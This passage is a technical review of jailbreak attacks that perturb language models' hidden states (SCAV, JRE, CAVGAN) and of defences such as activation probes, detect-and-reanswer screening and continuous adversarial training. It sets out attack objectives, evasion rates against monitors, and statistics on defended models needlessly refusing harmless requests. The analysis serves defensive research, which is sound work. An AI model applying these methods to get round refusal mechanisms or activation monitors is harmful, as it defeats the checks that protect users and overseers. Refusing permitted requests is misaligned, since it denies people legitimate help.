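P₀ is a low score chosen in advance. δ is kept small because large perturbations can make the model's answers repetitive or irrelevant. The shortest way across a plane is perpendicular to it, so every request at a given layer moves in the same direction, opposite to w, and only the distance varies. Li and colleagues describe SCAV as an iterative optimisation, but Xu and colleagues give an exact formula for a single layer.

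*Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes JRE, which uses pairs of harmful and harmless questions instead of a trained classifier. The questions in each pair have nearly the same wording, for example about poisoning a dog and pampering one. JRE subtracts the hidden state of the harmless question from that of the harmful one, averages these differences across pairs, and keeps the entries that vary least from pair to pair. It then subtracts the result from the hidden state of a new harmful request. Xu and colleagues object that the average difference between two groups need not be perpendicular to the plane that separates them. If the harmful questions also happened to be longer, for instance, part of the difference would reflect length. Pairing the questions reduces this problem but may not remove it.

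In Xu and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 judged that SCAV obtained relevant answers to about 92% of harmful requests across seven open-weight models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SCAV scored 96% on AdvBench, compared with 76% for JRE. The tests used only 50 requests from each collection, so a single request changes a score by two percentage points. The same kind of classifier can also help defenders. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines the scores from all layers into one vector to detect attacks on models that take both images and text.

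### What the generator and discriminator optimise

CAVGAN replaces SCAV's formula with a generator G. The generator receives the hidden state h of a harmful request and outputs a perturbation G(h), which makes the disguised hidden state h + G(h). Its objective has one term:

maximise over G: E_harmful[ log D(h + G(h)) ]

E_harmful is the average over harmful requests in the training data, and D is the discriminator's score, between 0 and 1. The generator does well when disguised requests get high scores.

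The discriminator's objective has three terms:

maximise over D: E_harmless[ log D(h) ] + E_harmful[ log(1 − D(h)) ] + E_harmful[ log(1 − D(h + G(h))) ]

The first term rewards high scores for harmless prompts. The second, which has no counterpart in an ordinary GAN, rewards low scores for undisguised harmful prompts. The third rewards low scores for disguised requests, which directly opposes the generator's objective.

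Li and colleagues' notation is easy to misread. In the equations that set out the problem, G is a classifier, and a high score means that a prompt is harmful. In the training objectives, G is the generator and D is the discriminator. If these objectives are maximised, as is standard for a GAN, a high D score means harmless. In the defence equation, the score is again written as G, and a high score again means harmful.

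The objectives are more plausibly meant to be maximised, although the paper calls them "losses", which are normally minimised. If they were minimised, the discriminator would learn most from examples it already classified correctly and least from its mistakes. When they are maximised, the classifier's output C(h) is the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the discriminator's output D(h) is the probability that it is harmless. Minimising them would remove this reversal, so that a high score meant harmful in both cases.

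A learned generator can be more flexible than SCAV, but it gives less control over the size of the perturbation. The perturbation can point in a different direction for each request, and the discriminator's boundary can be curved because the discriminator is a network with several layers. Li and colleagues define the problem with the perturbation limited to a radius ε, but their training objectives do not include this limit. Instead, they normalise the generator's weights, which restrains its output only indirectly. They think this is the main reason SCAV did better on some models.

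They also report success rates without perturbation sizes, so it is hard to tell how hard each method had to push. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) proposes a measure that would help, the Latent Vulnerability Score:

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + ξ)

S measures how harmless an answer is, y is the answer without the perturbation, y′ is the answer with it, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If S falls by 0.8, the score is about 0.58 for a perturbation of size 3 and 0.33 for one of size 10. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore score differently if their perturbations differ in size.

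Neither of CAVGAN's objectives includes the language model's answer. The discriminator stands in for whatever makes the model refuse, and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. Early in training this is a reasonable substitute, because the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is related to refusal. But the discriminator then learns to catch the generator's disguises, while the language model's weights stay the same. The generator may therefore end up learning to satisfy a criterion that doesn't determine whether the language model refuses.

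### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have only two entries and that the classifier has w = (1, 1) and b = −2. A harmful request sits at (1, 3). Its score is

σ(1 + 3 − 2) = σ(2) = 0.88

An attacker wants to lower this to 0.12, which is σ(−2), so the sum inside σ has to fall by 4. The smallest shift that achieves this lowers both entries equally. This shift, (−2, −2), is the SCAV solution. It has a length of about 2.83 and moves the request to (−1, 1).

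Retraining the classifier with the shifted point labelled as harmful gives w = (0, 2) and b = 0. The new classifier uses only the second entry. The table compares the two classifiers, including on a harmless prompt at (−1, −1).

| Point | First classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, (1, 3) | 0.88 | nearly 1 |
| Same request after the shift, (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Harmless prompt, (−1, −1) | 0.02 | 0.12 |

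The retrained classifier catches the disguised request and still passes the harmless prompt, but the attacker can look for a new shift. Starting again from (1, 3), the shortest shift that lowers the new score to 0.12 is (0, −4). This is longer than the first shift, so in this example retraining has made the disguise harder but not impossible. If the perturbation radius were 3, the lowest score the attacker could reach would be 0.5, at (1, 0).

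CAVGAN repeats this exchange during training, using networks instead of the two lines and small adjustments instead of exact solutions. In the example, retraining the classifier does not change the language model. If the model refused requests according to the first line, it would still answer the one at (−1, 1). The retrained classifier protects the model only if someone connects it as a detector.

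### Results on five models

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-8B, using requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT that were not in the training data. The table gives the attack success rates, based on GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

| Model | Requests | CAVGAN | SCAV | JRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 83.88% | 87.54% | 70.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 88.38% | 90.65% | 67.00% |
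| Mistral-8B | AdvBench | 94.29% | 78.26% | 65.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 79.38% | 70.92% | 52.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 83.27% | 88.81% | 66.92% |
| Mistral-8B | StrongREJECT | 94.77% | 78.05% | 62.13% |

The average success rate of 88.85% in the paper's abstract is the mean of CAVGAN's three AdvBench scores (83.88%, 88.38% and 94.29%). SCAV's mean on the same requests is 85.48%. CAVGAN was 16 points ahead on Mistral-8B, but SCAV did better on the other two models. On StrongREJECT, CAVGAN also beat SCAV on Qwen2.5-7B.

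StrongREJECT is the more useful test because CAVGAN was trained partly on AdvBench, whose requests are repetitive, so some AdvBench test requests may closely resemble training ones. CAVGAN averaged 85.81% on StrongREJECT, only about three points lower than on AdvBench, which suggests that the generator learned more than how to disguise particular AdvBench requests.

How CAVGAN compares with SCAV depends on what the judge is asked. For the scores in the table, GPT-4o gave a one-word verdict on whether an answer was safe, but an answer can be unsafe without doing what the user asked. When GPT-4o judged whether the answer addressed the request, CAVGAN's AdvBench average fell to 79.1%, below SCAV's 82.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAVGAN scored 70.41% on this measure but 86.73% for usefulness, which is odd, since an answer that does not address the request should not be useful. Li and colleagues do not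 explain how they converted the usefulness judge's grades, which run from 0 to 3, into percentages.

JRE may be a weak baseline. Its code was not public, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version and used the best of three settings. It scored between 78% and 84% by keyword matching, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues had reported 98% or more for JRE on AdvBench, although on different models. Xu and colleagues also got a lower score than the original paper on the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 80% instead of 100%. CAVGAN's large lead over JRE is therefore less informative than its mixed results against SCAV.

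The experiment also lacks a control with random perturbations of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the direction the generator learned and how much from perturbing the model at all.

Li and colleagues then applied CAVGAN to two larger models. It obtained answers that addressed 70.96% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-14B and 81.92% on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 70.41% on the 7-billion-parameter version. On StrongREJECT the figures were 70.28% and 71.88%. Larger models were evidently no harder to attack, at least within this family. The paper gives no SCAV or JRE results for the two larger models.

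### The choice of layer and the amount of training data

CAVGAN worked best near the middle of the network. Perturbing early layers left the text fluent but rarely overcame the model's refusal. Perturbing late layers produced a high success rate as measured by keyword matching, but much of the output was repeated or meaningless characters. Li and colleagues infer that the safety mechanism builds up gradually from layer to layer.

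Xu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Perturbing Llama 2 helped the attack at layers where harmful and harmless prompts were separable, but not at the lowest layer. They also found that perturbing one layer lowered the classifier's harmfulness score there, but the score could rise again in later layers. The later layers apparently recover some of the information that the perturbation hid.

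As Li and colleagues added training examples in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, CAVGAN's success rate rose from 66% to 98% and then fell to 91%. They attribute the drop to the simplicity of the two networks and the instability of GAN training. The test used only 100 requests, so differences of a few points near the top could be chance. They do not name the measure, but 98% is close to CAVGAN's keyword-matching score on this model (98.98%) and far from its score under GPT-4o's safety verdict (83.88%). The results may therefore reflect how often the model avoided stock refusals more than how often it gave harmful answers.

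### No text prompt comes out

The generator outputs a vector that CAVGAN never turns into words, so using it requires white-box access to the language model. The generator also learns from the hidden states of a single model, and Li and colleagues do not test whether its perturbations work on another.

The results therefore don't show that any text prompt could put a model into the same state. The generator can output any vector, while a prompt can only produce hidden states that the model computes from a sequence of tokens, and a disguised hidden state may lie far from all of those. Xu and colleagues also used their classifier to guide a search for text prompts, but these were much less effective than direct perturbations. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prompts obtained relevant answers to 60% of AdvBench requests, compared with 96% for the perturbations.

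## CAVGAN's discriminator: detecting disguised requests and answering again

Li and colleagues also use CAVGAN's discriminator as a defence, to screen prompts. In their tests it stopped most text jailbreaks, but some harmless requests also went unanswered. They did not test whether the adversarial training was responsible for these results, and their jailbreaks all used fixed templates, which are easier to detect than new jailbreaks.

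### Screening a prompt and answering again

The defence has four steps:

1. The prompt enters the language model as usual, and the discriminator receives its hidden state h from one intermediate layer.
2. The discriminator computes a score s(h) between 0 and 1. A high score means that the prompt looks harmful.
3. If the score is below a threshold p₀, the model answers normally.
4. If the score is p₀ or higher, the model starts again with a safety warning in front of the prompt.

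In symbols:

answer = M(Q) if s(h) < p₀, and M(W ⊕ Q) if s(h) ≥ p₀

M is the language model, Q is the user's prompt, and W is a warning that the input contains disguised harmful content, with an instruction to refuse, starting with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The model still writes the second answer itself, so it can comply with a harmful request despite the warning, or answer a harmless one that the discriminator flagged by mistake.

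The discriminator needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for training, plus the generator's disguised versions of the harmful ones. Answering again takes extra time, which Li and colleagues list as a drawback when users need quick replies.

This defence doesn't change the language model's weights, so without the detector the model is as easy to jailbreak as before. A company that runs a chatbot can add the detector to its servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

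The discriminator trains on perturbed hidden states, which only someone with white-box access can produce, and that person has no reason to run the detector. The training is therefore useful only if what the discriminator learns carries over to jailbreaks that people type as text. A possible exception is a service that accepts prompt embeddings from users, as vLLM can, because an attacker could alter the vectors without being able to remove the detector. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

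### Results on SafeEdit and Alpaca

Li and colleagues tested the defence on jailbreaks from SafeEdit, a benchmark with varied jailbreak templates, and on harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They compared it with SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, two defences that also leave the model's weights unchanged and that randomly alter the prompt to expose attacks. The table gives the defence success rate (DSR) and the benign answering rate (BAR).

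| Model | Measure | No defence | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM | CAVGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DSR | 25.12% | 54.22% | 78.60% | 91.12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BAR | 98.00% | 75.77% | 85.80% | 91.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DSR | 11.34% | 48.97% | 73.78% | 77.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BAR | 99.60% | 81.03% | 92.80% | 93.60% |
| Mistral-8B | DSR | 18.59% | 52.07% | 71.18% | 76.37% |
| Mistral-8B | BAR | 99.60% | 81.85% | 89.20% | 91.06% |

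CAVGAN did better than both alternatives on both measures for every model. Its lead over RA-LLM in defence success was 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and 5.2 on Mistral-8B.

The paper's abstract gives an average defence success rate of 84.17%, which is the mean for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B alone. Including Mistral-8B lowers it to 81.57%. The description of the experiment also mentions only Qwen and Llama, so Li and colleagues may have added Mistral later without updating the average.

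A second error makes the defence look worse than it was. The paper lists a relative fall of 10.06% in Qwen2.5-7B's benign answering rate, but the rate fell from 98.00% to 91.40%, a relative fall of 6.73%. Replacing 91.40 with 88.14, the reduction in attack success from the neighbouring column, gives 10.06%, so the likely cause is a spreadsheet slip.

The defence success rate depends on both how often the discriminator flags a jailbreak and how often the model then follows the warning. CAVGAN reduced the number of successful jailbreaks by 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 71% on Mistral-8B. Qwen's better result could mean that its discriminator was more accurate or that Qwen follows warnings more reliably. The paper doesn't report a separate detection rate that would distinguish between these explanations.

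Li and colleagues also do not say which measure they used to decide that a defence had succeeded. Elsewhere in the paper they use several measures of attack success, including keyword matching. Both of the openings that the warning asks for are on their list of refusal keywords, so under keyword matching the defence would count as successful whenever the model obeyed the instruction about its first words, whatever came next. Their own paper shows an answer that opens with "I cannot" and then gives unsafe content.

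The loss of harmless answers is significant for a system with many ordinary users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak. At the rates for Llama-3.1-8B, the defence would lose about 60 harmless answers per 1,000 requests and prevent 0.66 harmful ones, or about 90 lost for each one prevented. The loss could be greater on legitimate questions about sensitive topics than on Alpaca's everyday instructions.

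### Fixed templates and new jailbreaks

SafeEdit's templates predate the defence, so nobody designed them to get past it. Li and colleagues did not test the discriminator against their own generator after training, although that would have shown which network was stronger. They also did not test it against an attacker who knew about the discriminator and could adjust prompts until one passed, as adaptive attackers have done with text filters.

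In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) test probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they chose for further study missed 2.41% of the prompts made by applying publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests. It missed 42.46% when another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new disguise for each request. An automated check confirmed that the rewritten prompts still led to harmful answers.

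Kramár and colleagues call the second test "adaptive red teaming", but in its final form the rewriting model made one attempt per request and got no feedback from the probe. The miss rate was still more than 17 times higher. A high score on existing templates is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle new ones. We can't infer CAVGAN's miss rate from this result, because CAVGAN uses another kind of detector on other models.

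The probe's design also made a large difference. A plain linear probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens in the prompt, missed 70.48% of the publicly known jailbreaks. The better probe averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average, so a long harmless passage can't dilute a short harmful one.

### What adversarial training added

Li and colleagues credit adversarial training for the discriminator's accuracy, but they did not compare the discriminator with an ordinary classifier, such as the same network trained on the same 200 prompts without the generator's disguises. Simple classifiers can already separate familiar harmful and harmless prompts with high accuracy, so such a network might have done nearly as well. A second test, putting the warning in front of every prompt, would show how much of the protection came from the warning alone.

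Text jailbreaks often move a request's hidden state towards the harmless side, and so does the generator. If the two kinds of movement are similar, training the discriminator on the generator's vectors should help it detect text jailbreaks. But learning to catch vectors that no text could produce may not help against text, and could raise the scores of harmless prompts, as retraining did in the earlier toy example.

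*AGD* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Its three-stage method, Adversarial Game Defense, adjusts the model's internal values while the model writes an answer.

The first concerns attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The method treats a weight as abnormal if it lies outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

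where a quarter of the weights are below Q₁ and a quarter are above Q₃. A generator proposes a correction for each abnormal weight, and a discriminator tries to tell corrected weights from normal ones. The design is again a GAN, but here the generator makes repairs instead of attacks.

The second stage adjusts the outputs of attention heads, the units within a layer that compute attention in parallel. One small network pushes these outputs towards helpful answers and another towards harmless ones, until neither can do better by changing its own adjustment alone. In the third stage, a copy of the model fine-tuned to be safer, called the expert, influences the choice of each token:

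p = p_model + λ · (p_expert − p_model)

The larger λ is, the more the expert decides.

Pan and colleagues tested four kinds of text jailbreak on three older open-weight models, with 50 prompts of each kind. Each row of the table combines the results of all 600 attempts.

| Version of the defence | Successful attacks out of 600 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 403 |
| Full method | 6 |
| Simple average in place of the GAN's corrections | 40 |
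| No correction of attention weights | 36 |
| No adjustment of attention heads | 48 |
| No expert model | 317 |

The GAN's corrections reduced the number of successful attacks from 36 to 6, while replacing abnormal weights with a simple average did not help. Learned corrections were therefore useful in this system, but the test doesn't show that adversarial training was necessary, because a generator trained without a discriminator might have found equally good ones.

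Most of the protection came from the expert model. Without it, more than half of the attacks succeeded. In the same comparison, SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that also relies on a fine-tuned expert, let through only 24 attacks without any of the other adjustments. For Llama 2 without the expert, one table in the paper implies an average attack success rate of 8.5%, but another gives 5.5%.

The counts also depend on a strict definition of success, because GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. An answer rated 4 therefore counted as a success for the defence. The defence made Llama 2 only modestly worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on MT-bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 5.70 to 5.34.

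### Using signals from several layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also trained classifiers on internal representations, but used them to decide which parts of the network to skip. They reduced the hidden states and attention outputs at each layer to 20 underlying patterns. Simple classifiers could use these patterns to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight models tested, often from the early layers onwards. The defence then skips every layer at which the classifier puts the probability of a jailbreak above 70%.

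They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training, so that any protection would come from their method. It blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved 94 of 100 harmless answers. Skipping only the attention part of the layers blocked 61 and preserved 92. However, incoherent or truncated answers to jailbreaks counted as blocked. The results also include no count for the same model without the defence, so some of the 78 jailbreaks might have failed anyway.

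The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and none were produced by optimisation methods such as GCG. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through gave the model a persona or role. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that such prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of their influence survives when the model skips layers.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a detector that combines hidden states from five to eight layers in most of the models tested. Liu and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and measured how it responded to different disguises. They kept layers whose probes were accurate but had different weaknesses, because a disguise that fooled the probe at one layer was often detected at another. Disguises that changed a request's context or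 framing reduced refusals by 41%, but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, which is why such detectors can work.

Sentinel classified 84.3% of a labelled collection of prompts correctly, compared with 81.7% for JBShield, an earlier detector that treats layers separately. On a set of 5,000 jailbreaks, Sentinel scored 91.2% and JBShield 71.8%. But that set contains only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%.

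Detectors that read hidden states can be attacked too. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an attacker who knew the detector always evaded a single-layer version and evaded the full version in up to 58% of cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of more than 94% accuracy under adaptive attack. CAVGAN's discriminator reads one layer, so the single-layer result is the closer comparison.

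It is also uncertain how much a detector gains from reading the hidden states of the original run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some detectors on the run that produced an answer and others on a second run of the same model, after changing the wording or format of the conversation. The detectors had to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction planted in outside material had changed the model's answer.

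Detectors with access to the original run had a higher AUC than the best alternative in every setting, but by at most 0.014. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.95 when the second run contained the same text in a different format. The study did not cover jailbreaks. If the result holds for them, the main advantage of reading the original hidden states is that no second run is needed.

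### Activation classifiers in deployed models

The main reason AI companies give for using such detectors is that they need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic uses to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the model's activations (internal values such as hidden states). The probe has the same form as the linear classifier behind SCAV, but the best-performing version reads the hidden states from all layers together. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

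The probe runs throughout the conversation, including while the model writes its answer, whereas CAVGAN's discriminator scores only the prompt. This difference matters when a user splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, because the harmful content may become recognisable only when the model puts them back together.

When the probe's score is high, Anthropic's system runs a second classifier on the exchange and combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. With CAVGAN, the share of harmless requests answered fell by between 6 and 9 percentage points. The two systems were tested on different kinds of requests, and Anthropic's covers a much narrower set of topics, but the gap shows why a system should check a flagged request more closely before refusing it.

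Anthropic also had people try to break the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is much stronger evidence than a test on fixed templates, but it doesn't prove lasting security. Experts outside the main testing programme did find such methods against an earlier two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

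Google has also deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases, which they found more accurate than either alone. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their results look worse than Anthropic's partly because Kramár and colleagues count every missed prompt, while Anthropic's testers had to find one method that worked on most of the questions. Harmful cybersecurity requests also closely resemble legitimate ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first is a fast classifier that looks for sensitive topics rather than jailbreaks.

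Anthropic has continued to screen activations in newer models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported in June 2026 that the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 first check the model's internal activations for signs of misuse and then use a second classifier. The system blocks requests that it flags or sends them to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar arrangement for biology, where the company initially blocked almost all queries and accepted many false alarms. Like CAVGAN, these systems can give the user a second answer instead of an error message. But that answer comes from a model that has less knowledge of dangerous topics, so safety depends less on a warning working on a model that may already have been deceived.

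## Continuous adversarial training: hardening a model against altered input embeddings

Continuous adversarial training trains a model on perturbations of its input embeddings. Because this changes the model's own weights, the protection remains wherever the model is run, whereas a detector protects only the service that runs it. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two versions in 2024, CAT and CAPO, and found that training on embeddings that can't be typed as text also made small models much harder to jailbreak with text. In later tests, however, CAT models still often answered harmful requests that had been persuasively reworded, and they refused many harmless requests. ER-CAT, MixAT and WARDEN are newer methods designed to improve on these results.

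### One training step of CAT

Each harmful training example has a request x, a harmful answer y that the model should not give, and a refusal r, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The requests come from HarmBench's training data.

The training step begins with an attack that takes ten gradient steps to find δ*, the perturbation within the radius ε that makes the harmful answer most likely. This attack shifts the embedding of each token in the request slightly, whereas the one in *Soft Prompt Threats* adds vectors of any size after the request. The radius ε was between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model, although the paper gives two different values for Gemma and Phi-3.

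The algorithm then holds δ* fixed and updates the weights to reduce

L(θ) = −log p(r | E(x) + δ*) + log p(y | E(x) + δ*) − log p(a | q)

where q is an ordinary request and a is a good answer to it. The "toward" term rewards the refusal, the "away" term penalises the harmful answer, and the utility term keeps the model answering ordinary requests. There are seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

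Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.2 under the perturbation. The toward and away terms then add up to 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.01, the sum falls to 0.69 − 4.61 = −3.91.

The away term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments the term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, usually at −5 for the away term, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. Below the cut-off, the term should have almost no influence. The formula in the paper reverses this condition and would weaken the term only above the cut-off.

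The three-part loss comes from R2D2, an earlier method that Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench. R2D2 trains on text suffixes found with GCG. Its away term is −log(1 − p(y)), which levels off by itself as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this version of the term, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

### CAPO: a comparison with the original model

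CAPO needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are written p₀:

h = log [ p(r | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(r | x) ] − log [ p(y | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(y | x) ]

minimise over θ: (h − 1/(2β))²

The quantity h measures how much more strongly the trained model under attack prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be e², or about 7.4, times its original value. The loss increases if h exceeds the target, so there is no benefit to lowering the harmful answer's probability indefinitely.

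The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the square, which would make training push h away from its target. The minus sign is presumably left over from a related method that uses a logarithm instead of a square.

The original model sees the request without the perturbation. Perturbing its input as well made training unstable in a related version of the method.

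CAPO's loss limits how far the model's answers to harmful requests can move, but it doesn't directly measure how answers to harmless requests change. Researchers have to test each model to see whether the limit protects ordinary use, and the results vary a good deal.

### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, scored with its judge model, and on 40 harmless requests of their own. The table gives the success rates of three text attacks and the share of harmless requests the models answered.

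| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
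| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

The paper labels the Zephyr CAT row "CAPO", but its text and list of settings show that the row must be for CAT. It also gives two figures for PAIR against R2D2, 60% in the table and 40% in the text.

CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG and AutoDAN on every model. PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request, still succeeded as often as before on Phi-3 and almost as often on Mistral. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3. The paper describes this as complete robustness to every attack tried, but a fourth attack in the appendix, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

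A control experiment shows that the perturbations were responsible for the improvement. CAPO reduced GCG's success on Gemma by 52.5 percentage points, while the same training without perturbations reduced it by 2.5. On Phi-3, training without perturbations made GCG slightly more successful. The CAVGAN experiments had no such control, so the case for adversarial training is stronger here. A version of CAPO with a single attack step reduced GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 points, but it lowered benchmark scores somewhat more than the standard version did.

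Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's robustness to embedding attacks and its robustness to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would have with only four data points, all from versions of Gemma, so the result is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace text attacks in safety tests.

The protection also depends on the perturbation radius. The trained models resisted embedding attacks within the radius used in training, but an attack of unlimited size broke all of them. CAT and CAPO therefore don't stop someone who has the weights and can insert any vectors they like, and their practical use is in defending against attacks written as text.

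### How much cheaper the training is

R2D2 needs about 166 million passes through the network for the whole training. CAPO needs about 553,000, which is 299 times fewer, and CAT needs 234,000, about 708 times fewer.

The difference in dollar cost is much smaller. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, estimate that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, roughly a tenth as much. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, according to its developers, and CAT took under seven hours on two. Comparing pass counts overstates the saving because some passes take more computation than others, and a processor can test many candidate suffixes in parallel. A tenfold saving is still substantial, particularly for a developer who has to repeat the training for each new model.

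### Refusing harmless requests

R2D2's low score on harmless requests had gone unnoticed because researchers tested safety and knowledge in different formats. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends. Safety tests used the template, but standard knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, did not. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3%. With it, R2D2 answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests.

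R2D2 had apparently learned to recognise the grammar of its training requests, which are mostly commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely for one. Polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request that it had refused as a command.

Models trained with CAT still refuse some harmless requests, though fewer than R2D2 does. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions using the chat template. The undefended Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. Dékány and colleagues used a harder test, XSTest, whose 250 harmless requests are designed to expose needless refusals. The undefended Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version about half and R2D2 about a third. The 40 harmless requests in the original paper were evidently too easy to show how often the CAT version refuses needlessly.

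Fu and Wang tested how well CAT models answer everyday instructions by having a judge model compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. Mistral-7B won 91.0% of comparisons before CAT but only 15.8% after it. Vicuna's win rate fell from 76.9% to 36.7%, whereas Qwen2.5's fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%. Fu and Wang had already relaxed the cut-offs because the original ones did even more damage to most of the models, including Mistral and Vicuna. They also trained different parts of the network than Xhonneux and colleagues did, so the exact drops may not apply to the original version of CAT. Even so, multiple-choice scores are clearly a poor measure of whether an adversarially trained model is still a good assistant.

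### Why training on vectors might protect against text

The perturbations used in training are too small to cover the vectors that text attacks produce. Two token embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 lengths apart, while ε is at most 0.3, so replacing one token with another usually takes the prompt well outside the region used in training. A suffix adds whole tokens that the training examples did not contain. To resist these attacks, the model must therefore generalise from small changes in vectors to large changes in text.

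Fu and Wang offer the first mathematical account of how this could happen. They study a much simpler model, with an embedding matrix W and one attention layer without softmax. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear rule, y = w · x, and one unsolved example. The rule's weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to estimate them from the solved examples.

During training, an attacker shifts the embedding Wxᵢ of each solved example by up to ε to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. In the test, the attacker instead changes the inputs xᵢ themselves, before the embedding step. It can alter the last M examples by up to ρ each, which is the theory's equivalent of a text suffix. The average error R under this attack satisfies

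R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

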